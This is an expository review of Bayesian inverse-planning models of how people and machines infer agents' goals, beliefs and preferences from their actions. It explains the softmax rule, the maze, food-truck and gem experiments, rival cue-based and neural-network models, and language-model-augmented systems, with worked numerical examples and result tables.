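"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In these mazes every move succeeds, but the same mathematics can describe golf, where a shot may land in several places, by giving each outcome a probability.

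A good planner considers the whole route to the goal and not only the next step. The model therefore gives each action *a* a value Q for an agent with goal *g*:

Q(a, g) = −(cost of a) − (expected cost of getting from there to g)

Suppose the goal is three squares to the east with nothing in the way. A step east costs 1 and leaves 2 more to go, so its Q is −3. A diagonal step to the northeast costs 1.41 and leaves a diagonal and a straight step, which cost 2.41, so its Q is about −3.83. Staying put has a Q of −4. A computer can find these values for a whole maze by starting at the goal, where the remaining cost is zero, and working outward.

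People don't always take the best step, and an observer who assumed that they did would have no explanation for the smallest detour. The model therefore uses the softmax choice rule, on which better actions are exponentially more probable:

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. If β is 0, the agent ignores costs and all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the agent almost always takes the best action. At intermediate values, it makes mistakes that add little cost more often than mistakes that add a lot. Only differences in Q affect the choice, because a cost that all actions share cancels out. In the full model, the expected cost of the remaining route also allows for the agent's later mistakes, so the computer recalculates the costs and the choice probabilities until both settle.

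### From actions back to goals

The observer starts with a prior probability for each goal, which is how likely she thinks the goal is before the agent moves. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed action under that goal. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(first action | g) × P(second action | g) × …

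To forecast the next action, she works out how likely it is under each goal and averages the results, giving more weight to goals that she now considers more probable:

P(next action | actions) = the sum over all goals of P(next action | g) × P(g | actions)

For example, suppose a man is equally likely at first to be walking to door A or door B. A step to the left adds nothing to his path if he wants A and two units if he wants B. A step to the right does the opposite. With β = 1, a man who wants A steps left with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, and a man who wants B does so with probability 0.12. After the observer sees one step to the left, her probability for A is therefore 0.88. After two, it is 0.88² ÷ (0.88² + 0.12²), or 0.98.

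After one step, the chance that the next step will also favor A is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. The observer is less sure of the next step than of the goal, because she could be wrong about the goal, and the man could take a wrong step even if his goal is A. The table shows how the results depend on β.

| β | Probability of A after one step | Probability of A after two steps | Chance, after one step, that the next also favors A |
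|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 0.96 |

The more efficient an observer thinks the man is, the more she learns from a single step, and she learns nothing if she thinks he walks at random. The prior matters too. If the man goes to door B nine times out of ten, then with β = 1 one step to the left raises the probability of A from 0.10 to only 0.45.

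When the surroundings change, the observer keeps her probabilities for the goals and recalculates the cost of each action, so the model predicts the straight path once the barrier is gone.

### Simulating the infant experiments

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, presented the 2005 version of the model and applied it to the barrier experiment, using slightly altered scenes on a grid. In this version, the agent has either a simple goal, which is a place to reach, or a complex goal, which is a place to reach by way of some other point, such as a spot high above the ground. The prior favors simple goals.

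When an obstacle stood in the way, a simple goal explained the curved path, so once the obstacle was gone, the model gave the straight path a much higher probability than the curved one. When there was no obstacle, a curved path was an unlikely way to pursue a simple goal, so the probability of a complex goal rose, and the two test paths became about equally probable. If infants look longer at less probable events, the simulation matches their behavior in both groups.

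The model explains the control group's result differently from Gergely and Csibra. In their theory, infants who have watched pointless jumps have no goal to predict from, whereas in the model, two possible goals lead to opposite predictions that happen to balance. Each further pointless jump adds evidence that the agent wants to pass through the high point, so an infant who reasoned like the model should eventually expect another jump and look longer at the straight path. Wik's pooled control groups showed a slight difference in this direction, but it was not reliable.

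The same paper simulated the experiment in which an adult switches on a lamp with her forehead, again modeling the action as movement around an obstacle. After three detours that an obstacle explained, the model favored the direct path at test. When no obstacle explained the same three detours, it favored the detour, much as infants copied the forehead press when the adult's hands were free. The simulation shows that the original finding is consistent with efficiency reasoning, but it does not rule out the later claims that posture or distraction explains what infants copied.

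Baker's team also collected judgments from 16 adults, who watched a mouse run through a box to a piece of cheese four times, each time from a different starting point. In one condition, the mouse always ran more or less directly. In the other, it always passed through the same unmarked spot in the middle. The first run was identical in both conditions. After each run, the adults rated which of two paths the mouse was more likely to take from a new starting point.

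At first, adults in both conditions expected the direct path. Those who kept seeing the mouse pass through the middle grew more confident with every run that it would do so again. Deduction alone would not produce this gradual change, because each run was compatible with both goals. In the model, the prior favors the simple goal, and each detour makes that goal somewhat less probable.

### Three experiments with mazes

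The model's main test is a set of three experiments by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly turns around and starts running the other way. She may be behaving erratically on the way to a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and set off for her next destination. The researchers turned each explanation into a model:

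- The single-goal model assumes that the agent has one fixed goal, so it can only explain a detour as a mistake.
- The changing-goal model assumes that the agent may switch goals after any step, with a probability that the researchers fit to the data.
- The subgoal model assumes that the agent may intend to pass through one other place on its way to the final goal.

They compared these with a heuristic that uses only the agent's latest step and takes the goal to be whatever the agent just moved toward. The models' results can differ sharply. Suppose the man in the earlier example takes two steps to the left and then one to the right, with β = 1. The single-goal model gives door A a probability of 0.88, since two steps favor it and one counts against it. A model in which he switches doors with probability 0.25 after each step gives 0.26, and the heuristic gives 0.12.

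In the first experiment, 16 volunteers from MIT's subject pool watched 99 short animations of a circle moving through a maze, seen from above. The researchers told them that each circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom of the maze, and in some displays it had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the volunteers chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it.

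The volunteers' answers depended on routes that the alien had not taken. When it went around a solid wall, they thought goals A and B about equally likely, because the shortest path to either led around the wall. When the wall had a gap that led more directly to B and the alien went around anyway, they thought B much less likely. In some of these displays, the alien's latest steps pointed equally toward A and B, but the volunteers still rated A nearly twice as likely. The heuristic, which ignored the earlier detour, predicted about the same rating for both.

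In the second experiment, 16 other volunteers watched each path to its end and then judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 volunteers watched an alien travel to the same place up to four times and then predicted which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. Some aliens took detours to get around a wall, and others took detours through the same square each time for no apparent reason.

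The table shows the correlation between each model's output and the volunteers' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The researchers fitted each model's parameters on some of the displays and tested it on the rest, so that a model would not score higher just because it had more parameters to adjust.

| Model | Experiment 1: the current goal | Experiment 2: an earlier goal | Experiment 3: the next path |
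|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, the changing-goal model did only slightly better than the heuristic (p = .032), and all four models gave similar answers for most displays. The difference came from the displays with a gap in the wall. The heuristic also involves some planning, because the researchers built it as a special case of the changing-goal model and it still calculates how costly the latest step would be under each goal. Its errors show that people take the whole path into account, but not that they calculate costs.

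Experiment 2 separated the models more clearly, partly because of its design. The single-goal and subgoal models assume one final goal for the whole path, so each model's prediction was the same at every point along it. But asking people which goal the alien had in mind at a particular moment may have suggested that the goal could change, a possible bias that Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

Experiment 3 is the only one of the three in which people predicted an action. The volunteers inferred a subgoal when the alien repeatedly made detours that no obstacle explained, and more strongly when the detours were longer. They did not infer one when a wall explained the detour. The subgoal model shows the same pattern because it divides its prior among many possible places. Suppose the alien is as likely to have a subgoal as not, and the subgoal is equally likely to be at any of 100 squares. A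 subgoal at any particular square is then 100 times less likely than no subgoal. If a detour through a square is ten times as likely when the alien has a subgoal there, that subgoal is still ten times less likely than no subgoal after one detour, equally likely after two, and ten times as likely after three.

The changing-goal model fits best in the first two experiments, with β = 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while the subgoal model fits best in the third, with β = 5. To explain the differences in β, the researchers suggest that the aliens moved less erratically in the third experiment, and that people expected more erratic behavior in the second because its instructions mentioned scientists who were unsure how aliens decide where to go. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

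Different models may fit best in different experiments because people choose the kind of goal that best explains what they have seen, as an ideal learner would. The changing-goal model made the aliens' movements most probable in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. These probabilities were calculated without the volunteers' ratings, but the same models also fit those ratings best.

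### What the agent sees and believes

In the 2009 model, an agent's action depends on its goal and its actual surroundings. The model expresses the teleological stance as an equation, and it cannot represent an agent that is mistaken about its surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to such agents.

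In the main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, and a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean truck. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, so they explain his path by a goal that is absent from the scene.

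The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the world and acts on what it believes about the rest. The observer infers what the agent saw and what it believed, along with what it wants:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

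The first factor is the same softmax rule, applied to what the agent expects. The second assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The third assumes that the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight.

A walk around the building is ambiguous evidence, because a strong preference can make up for a weak expectation, and vice versa. Suppose the student values the Korean truck at 4 units and the Mexican truck at 10, the extra effort of walking around the building subtracts 1 unit, and turning back subtracts another. If *p* is the chance that the Mexican truck is there, looking has an expected value of 9p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 4 if *p* is above 0.29. If he values the Mexican truck at only 6, *p* has to be above 0.67. An observer who sees him set off should infer either a strong preference or a strong expectation. If he finds the Lebanese truck and turns back, she also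 learns that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In the second, 176 people recruited online saw only an agent's path through a space with three hidden food carts and judged where the carts were. They knew which carts the agent preferred, but not which were open. The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions and with a weighted combination of motion cues, such as how far the agent moved toward each truck, with the weights fitted to people's ratings.

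| Model | What the agent wants | What it believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Actions cost nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model in which the agent always knows the truth cannot predict ratings of false beliefs, but it was also worse than the full model at predicting what people thought the agent wanted. In these scenarios, people's judgments about desires seem to depend on what they think the agent believed. But participants were asked about beliefs throughout the first experiment, so it does not test Csibra and Gergely's suspicion that adults usually ignore mental states. The second experiment comes closer to testing it, because participants only had to locate the carts. The full model again did best.

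Two details weaken the results. First, the motion cues predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, although they predicted desires and cart locations much less well. Second, the 73 scenarios are largely variations on seven types. People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and the model did not predict the small differences (partial r = 0.066). The correlation of 0.91 for desires therefore comes mostly from differences between the seven types. The model predicted differences in belief within a type somewhat better (partial r = 0.28).

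### Costs against rewards

The 2009 model assumes that the agent will reach its goal whatever the cost. In reality, people give up on things that are too much trouble, and what is easy for one person is hard for another. Jara-Ettinger et al. (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people understand each other as choosing whatever gives the greatest reward after subtracting the cost:

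utility = reward − cost

The naive utility calculus is the everyday assumption that people choose actions by weighing rewards against costs. It is called "naive" because it is not a scientific theory of how people choose. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer both the reward and the cost from what someone does. According to *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, children and adults can use this assumption to infer what people want, what they know, how competent they are and whether they deserve praise or blame. Ten-month-olds who expect an agent to choose the goal it worked harder for may be making a simple inference of this kind.

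An observer can infer more about someone's preferences from an action that took more effort. Suppose that a cracker is within a boy's reach and a cookie is on a high shelf, which takes 3 extra units of effort to reach. He might prefer cookies to crackers by 1 unit, or crackers to cookies by 1 unit. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives him a 12% chance of climbing for the cookie if he prefers cookies and a 2% chance if he prefers crackers. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, a boy who climbs is 6.6 times as likely to prefer cookies as crackers. A boy who takes the cracker is only 1.1 times as likely to prefer crackers as cookies, because most boys who prefer cookies would also take the cracker. An observer who ignored the effort would treat the two choices as equally informative.

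An observer usually can't separate reward from cost by seeing a single choice. The boy may have stayed on the floor because he didn't want the cookie much, or because he is a poor climber. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues distinguish aspects of cost and reward that are the same for everyone from those that depend on the person. The shelf is equally high for every child, but a tall one reaches it more easily. To tell weak desire from weak ability, an observer needs to see the boy in other situations, for example with the cookie on the table. If he takes it then, the height of the shelf probably stopped him before.

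Under this model, infants' expectations of efficiency are also only limited evidence that they understand cost. In the barrier scene, the goal is fixed and only the path varies, so infants need to compare the costs of different paths but not weigh those costs against rewards. To predict whether an agent will act at all, an observer has to put effort and reward on the same scale. Models that infer costs and rewards together fit adults' judgments better than models that infer only goals.

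### What a high correlation shows

Correlations above 0.9 show that people's judgments rise and fall with the model's output across many displays, but not how people reach those judgments. In the example with two doors, each step to the left multiplies the odds on A by the same number, about 7.4 when β = 1, and each step to the right divides them by it. An observer could therefore match the model exactly by subtracting the number of right steps from the number of left steps and looking up the probability for that difference, without considering costs or plans. This method would fail if a wall were added across one of the routes, so displays with changed obstacles are more informative than long series of similar ones.

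Baker and colleagues accept this limit. In their 2017 paper, they call inverse planning a "computational-level" theory, using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem the mind solves and the procedure it uses. Their program evaluates every combination of beliefs and desires at once, but they don't claim that people do. For example, someone watching the student could first infer from his whole path which food he likes, without guessing at his beliefs, and then work out what he must have expected to find. They also suggest that a neural network could learn to approximate the model's answers without planning each time. The correlations also don't show whether an observer who does plan uses a theory of other people or her own planning abilities, and Baker and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their models fit either interpretation.

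A model can also correlate highly with people's judgments and still be wrong. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier report of the first two maze experiments, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) tested a version in which the agent picks a new goal at random at every step. This is an implausible account of how agents behave, but the version's predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's ratings of the current goal. Most paths in the displays end by heading toward the likely goal, so almost any model that uses the latest movement will score well. Comparing models, especially on displays where their predictions differ, is therefore more informative than the size of any one correlation.

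Correlation also ignores scale. If people's ratings ran from 0.1 to 0.9 and a model's output only from 0.4 to 0.6, the two could still correlate perfectly. In the food-truck experiment, the output based on motion cues correlated well with people's ratings of belief, but it fell mostly into two clusters, while people's ratings were more varied. Plots of each model's output against people's ratings show this difference.

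The researchers compared the model with average ratings, which may not describe any individual. If two thirds of the volunteers were certain of goal A and the rest were certain of B, the average probability assigned to A would be 0.67, even though nobody was unsure. The gradual changes that the model predicts could then come from different people switching abruptly at different moments. Testing the model against each person's ratings would show whether individuals hold graded opinions, but it would require many more judgments per person.

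All of these experiments also make the observer's task easier than it is in daily life. The instructions explain that the shape on the screen is an agent with goals and usually list the places it might be going, and people have as much time as they like to rate the options. In daily life, an observer has to decide whether something is pursuing a goal and which goals to consider, often while it is still moving. The food-truck study also left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have behaved as the figure did, so its results don't show how people interpret an agent that plans badly.

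## Rivals to inverse planning and the problem of imperfect agents

An observer can often guess a person's goal correctly from the direction of movement, without a model of planning. Someone walking toward a door, for example, is usually going to the door. Inverse-planning models fit adults' judgments well, but in two of Baker's three maze experiments, a heuristic that used only the agent's latest step did nearly as well. Inverse planning also seems to require too much computation, because in its original form the agent considers every route to its goal, and the observer repeats that planning for every goal the agent might have.

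### Guessing goals from movement

On a cue-based account, the observer infers an agent's goal from features of its movement, such as its direction, its speed and whether the agent is getting closer to something, because she has learned which goals usually go with which features. This is fast, but it should fail when an obstacle forces the agent to move in a misleading way. For example, a cornered mouse may have to run toward a cat because the only way out is behind the cat. The movement looks like an approach, and the observer has to consider the mouse's options to see that it is an escape.

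Several groups have tested cue-based models and inverse planning on the same judgments. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues modeled how people decide whether one agent is helping or hindering another, for instance in getting up a hill. Their inverse-planning model matched people's judgments better than a cue-based alternative. *Adventures in Flatland* used scenes in which figures push, lift and carry things. A model that combined inverse planning with a physics simulation explained people's interpretations better than a statistical model with hand-chosen cues or one that learned its cues with a neural network.

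*Social MDP* compared inverse planning with a cue-based model on 98 scenarios in which agents helped or hindered each other to different degrees. Inverse planning correlated at 0.76 with people's judgments of the agents' social goals and at 0.64 with their judgments of physical goals. The cue-based model correlated at 0.19 and 0.06. The 0.06 looks too low for a fair test of cues, since an agent's heading alone should help predict where it is going. In all three comparisons, researchers who favored planning models chose which cue-based model to test against.

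Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built a stronger rival, a neural network called SocialGNN. It represents each frame of a video as a graph whose nodes are agents, each with a position and velocity, and whose links show which agents are touching. It combines the frames over time and classifies the interaction. The network has no explicit model of goals or physics, but it predicted people's judgments of social interactions in both animations and natural videos. Malik and Isik conclude that people can make such judgments without modeling minds. The result shows that the judgments can be made without inverse planning, but it doesn't show that people make them that way. Recognizing a type of interaction may also be easier than predicting where someone will go once a wall has moved.

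A later brain-imaging study, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, compared SocialGNN with an inverse-planning model called SIMPLE. SIMPLE generates possible goals and relationships, simulates the movements they would produce and compares these with the video. Both models explained activity that simpler visual models could not, both in the superior temporal sulcus, which processes other people's movements, and in regions that people use to think about minds. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match the first and SIMPLE to match the second. People may therefore use both methods when they watch the same scene.

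Observers can also use timing, which the original inverse-planning model ignores. Someone who hesitates before a move may be pursuing a goal that is hard to achieve. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) varied an actor's moves, how long it thought before key steps and whether its possible goals were achievable. Thinking time affected people's confidence but did not seem to be their main consideration. People slightly favored an achievable goal before they saw any moves, but shifted toward an unachievable one when the moves pointed to it. The efficiency principle has trouble explaining this shift, because no action is an efficient way to achieve an unachievable goal. The observers must have allowed for an actor who did not know the goal was unachievable or had planned badly.

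### A plan for every goal

To apply the softmax rule exactly, the observer needs to know the value of every available action under every possible goal. She has to solve the agent's planning problem once per goal before she can interpret its first step. This is easy in a small maze, but the number of states grows quickly when agents can also move things. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a puzzle in which an agent collects single-use keys to reach one of three gems behind locked doors. The positions of the agent, keys and doors combine into about 100,000 states.

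One solution is to assume that the agent can't solve the whole planning problem either. It searches a limited number of possibilities, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The length of each search varies randomly, and very short or very long searches are unlikely. The search is also noisy, so the agent sometimes explores an unpromising route.

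The observer then keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent acts, she gives more weight to guesses whose plans predicted the action and drops those that fit badly. She extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end. She also occasionally reconsiders dropped goals, favoring those that now seem close.

The table compares this method with one that computes the softmax rule by planning over all states. The last two columns show how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent had completed three quarters of its path.

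| Task | Possible goals | Setup time, full planning | Setup time, limited planner | Correct, full planning | Correct, limited planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picks up a passenger | 3 | 2.2 s | 13.0 s | 92% | 67% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 3,326 s | 3.3 s | 33% | 74% |
| Stacking letters into words | 5 | 687 s | 20.8 s | 56% | 91% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 18,038 s | 375 s | 5% | 87% |

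Full planning does best on the taxi task, which has only 125 states. It does badly on the others mainly because the researchers stopped it before it had finished planning. When they gave the full planner the agent's path in advance, so that it could focus on the relevant states, it identified the goal slightly more often than the limited planner in the three larger tasks. The limited planner's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation, which matters for a theory of what people do in a few seconds.

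The limited planner's test was also easier than the table suggests, because the wasteful paths came from the kind of agent it assumes. On paths made by five people, the planner was right 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the words.

### Inferring goals from failed attempts

The two kinds of model disagree most when a limited planner fails. Suppose an agent wants a gem behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door, when it should have collected two other keys before starting, and can no longer reach the gem. A softmax agent knows the best route but makes random slips. An observer who assumes such an agent takes the move as evidence that the gem is not the goal, while one who assumes short-sighted planning takes it as evidence that the gem is the goal.

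In a small pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, eight people watched ten paths, six of them wasteful or failed. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planner model and at 0.51 with the softmax model. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) followed up with larger samples in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* and modeled three kinds of mistake: planning badly, carrying out a plan clumsily and temporarily confusing the goal with a similar one.

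In the first experiment, 18 people judged which gem an agent wanted in 16 paths. When the agent wasted its key, people recognized the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see the gem was now out of reach. The softmax model switched to the only gem the agent could still get. Across all paths, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgments.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one scenario the agent spelled "paer", and people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model gave "reap" a higher probability, since "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Overall, the full model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.86.

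When the only mistakes were clumsy actions, simpler models with random slips did slightly better than the full model in both experiments. The softmax model also did well on short-sighted plans in the word task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which look like slips. The case for modeling limited planning therefore depends on larger errors, especially those the agent cannot reverse.

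Alanqary's team also asked people whether they had seen a mistake. People noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem task and 70% in the word task, but correctly identified a clumsy action as clumsy only 20% of the time. Apparently, people can allow for a mistake without being able to say what kind it was.

### What behavior cannot reveal

An agent that locks itself out of a gem may have planned badly, or it may have planned perfectly and wanted to use up its keys. Both explanations fit the path. The softmax rule shows how general this problem is. It multiplies the value of each action by β, which sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action, and only the product affects the probabilities. If a boy usually picks a cookie over a cracker that is equally easy to reach, he may like cookies much more but choose unreliably, or like them only slightly more and choose reliably.

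| Value of the cookie | Value of the cracker | How he chooses | Probability that he takes the cookie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | β = 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | β = 2 | 0.88 |
| −3 | −1 | β = −1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | By habit, whatever the values | 0.88 |

Doubling β and halving the difference in value is harmless, since the boy still prefers the cookie. Flipping both signs instead describes a boy who prefers the cracker but reliably picks the option he likes less. An observer who believed this would predict his choices just as well, but would give him the cracker if she wanted to be kind.

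Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem extends beyond the softmax rule. They call whatever turns an agent's wants into behavior its planner. For any behavior and any set of wants, some planner connects the two, even if it does so by ignoring the wants. In a longer series of choices, the sign-flipped agent has to plan for the outcome it likes least, but a planner that does this always exists. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

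Choosing the simplest explanation probably does not pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the wants. The sign-flipped explanation needs only a few extra symbols, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler still, such as that the agent wants to do exactly what it does at every moment. That explanation adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior, whereas a sensible one also has to specify the agent's biases, including how strong each one is and when it applies. The claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture supported by examples, and the lengths depend partly on the programming language.

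People still often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. The efficiency principle is one of these, because it rules out an agent that pursues the opposite of its goal. Inverse-planning models add others, for example that β is positive and that the agent wants one of the gems. With such assumptions, observers can again learn from watching the agent in different situations.

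The shared assumptions must come from somewhere other than behavior alone. They may be innate, or an observer may start from her knowledge of her own wants and suppose that others pursue theirs as she pursues hers. The proof does not favor either source, but it does show that an infant could not have learned the efficiency principle just by recording what people do, unless she already had some assumption about how wants lead to actions.

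The sign-flipped and sensible explanations predict the same behavior everywhere, so an observer who only needs to predict behavior can use either. But the explanation that the agent wants to do exactly what it does only records its observed behavior, so the observer cannot use it to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, such as when a barrier is removed.

### Where the candidate goals come from

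All of these models start with a short list of possible goals. In daily life nobody gives an observer this list, and inverse planning takes more computation as the list gets longer. An observer who considers 500 goals, searches 100 steps per move for each goal and watches ten moves has to simulate 500,000 steps.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, propose that people use cues to come up with possible goals, then test those goals by inverse planning. They used the word-stacking task again, but told people only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words. In the model, a program that has learned which letters tend to occur together completes the partial word on the table. If someone puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, the program may suggest "pink". If the person then puts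 *t* on top of *p*, the program still suggests "pink", but inverse planning makes that goal less likely because the *p* is now covered.

One hundred people typed their guesses as the towers grew, and the researchers scored how much each model's probabilities overlapped with people's average guesses. A score of 1 means the two are identical. The researchers avoided correlation, which can be high just because most words have zero probability in both lists.

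| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposals tested by planning, two guesses at a time | 0.35 |
| Proposals without a test | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| One half of the participants against the other | 0.44 |

These differences are small, so the scenarios in which the methods give different answers are more informative. When the cue suggested a word that the moves made irrational, people identified the goal far more often than the untested proposals did, which suggests that people do some planning. In other scenarios, the first moves hinted at a misleading word, such as "atom" or "custom". People fixed on that word and gave it up slowly, as the model does when it holds only two guesses. An exact reasoner would have considered many other words from the start.

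The researchers excluded 36 of 800 responses because people never updated their guesses and another 139 because they added guesses but never removed any, treating both as failures to follow instructions. But people who never drop a guess may not be testing their guesses, so the exclusions could make people look more like planners than they are.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, could propose goals for a wider range of tasks than completing words. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) had already described a system that used a language model to turn a written scene into a planning problem and then inferred goals with the softmax rule. The paper notes that this rule covers random errors but not systematic ones.

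Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, relied more on the language model. The model lists hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one, and Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities of the hypotheses. In a test modeled on the food trucks, an agent walks toward a Japanese restaurant that it can't yet see, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. The system assigned a probability of 48.4% to the correct order of preferences, out of 20 hypotheses. The same language model assigned it 1.2% when asked directly. The test compared the system's answer with the justified conclusion, not with people's judgments. The system has no planner in the usual sense, because the language model estimates how likely each action is.

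Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, kept inverse planning but used a language model to set up the problem. The language model takes the instructions and pictures given to human participants and writes a program that describes the surroundings, the possible actions and what the agent might want or believe. An inverse-planning program then computes the answer. The table shows how closely this method's answers correlate with people's judgments. It also includes a version in which the language model wrote the same description but answered the questions itself, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that worked directly from the pictures and instructions.

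| Judgment | Full system | No inverse planning | o3 | Half of the people against the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | |
| Astronaut: rewards of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | |
| Astronaut: costs of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | |
| Gems: a key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gems: a door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
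| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another color | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gems: two players cooperate | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In the gem tasks, the full system agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the food-truck task, it matched Baker's hand-built model for beliefs (0.78) but not for desires (0.91), although Baker's figures come from 73 scenarios and the full system's from 78.

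Making the keys reusable is a version of the barrier test, because it changes the rules while the agent's movements stay the same. In one scene, the agent passes a nearby blue key and heads for one farther away. If each key opens only one door, people think the agent wants gem B, since an agent after any other gem would have taken the nearer key. If keys are reusable, the farther key can also open the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. The full system's judgments changed in the same way. o3 instead rated A and B about equally likely when each key opened one door, and favored B when keys were reusable. The other language models also favored B with reusable keys.

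Ying's team helped the system by giving it the agent's possible actions and the size of the grid, and by having it read each picture one square at a time. People work out much of this for themselves. Removing inverse planning made the system much worse, but the language model inside it, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is small. The larger o3, without a separate planning program, did about as well as the full system in five of the nine comparisons, and newer models may do better still.

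## What neural networks trained on behavior learn about agents

OpenAI's o3 often judged agents' goals much as people do, although nobody had written the efficiency principle into it. A neural network makes predictions by passing an input through layers of numerical weights, and training adjusts these weights until the predictions fit a set of examples. If the agents in the examples usually take the most efficient way to what they want, a network might come to predict the most efficient way for any agent, much as infants seem to. Or it might learn a narrower rule that works for the examples but fails elsewhere.

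### A network that watched simulated agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) introduced ToMnet, an early network that learned to predict agents' behavior without a built-in model of planning. ToMnet condenses an agent's behavior in a few small grid worlds into a short list of numbers, then predicts what the agent will do in a new world. It is trained this way on many different agents, so it has to learn to predict an unfamiliar agent's behavior from little evidence.

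The simplest agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. Some nearly always went in one direction, while others went in all of them. ToMnet's predictions came close to the best that Bayes' rule allows, but each version of the network predicted the kind of agent it had trained on better than it predicted other kinds.

The researchers then created agents with goals. Each agent strongly preferred one of four objects in a grid with randomly placed walls. It received a small penalty for every step and a larger one for walking into a wall, and it always took the best route. After it observed an agent in one grid, ToMnet's predictions of that agent's next move and final object in another grid resembled what the agent did. ToMnet also made sensible predictions about agents it had never observed. For example, it predicted that an agent in a corner would move out of it, and that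 an agent shut in with a single object would take that object to avoid further penalties.

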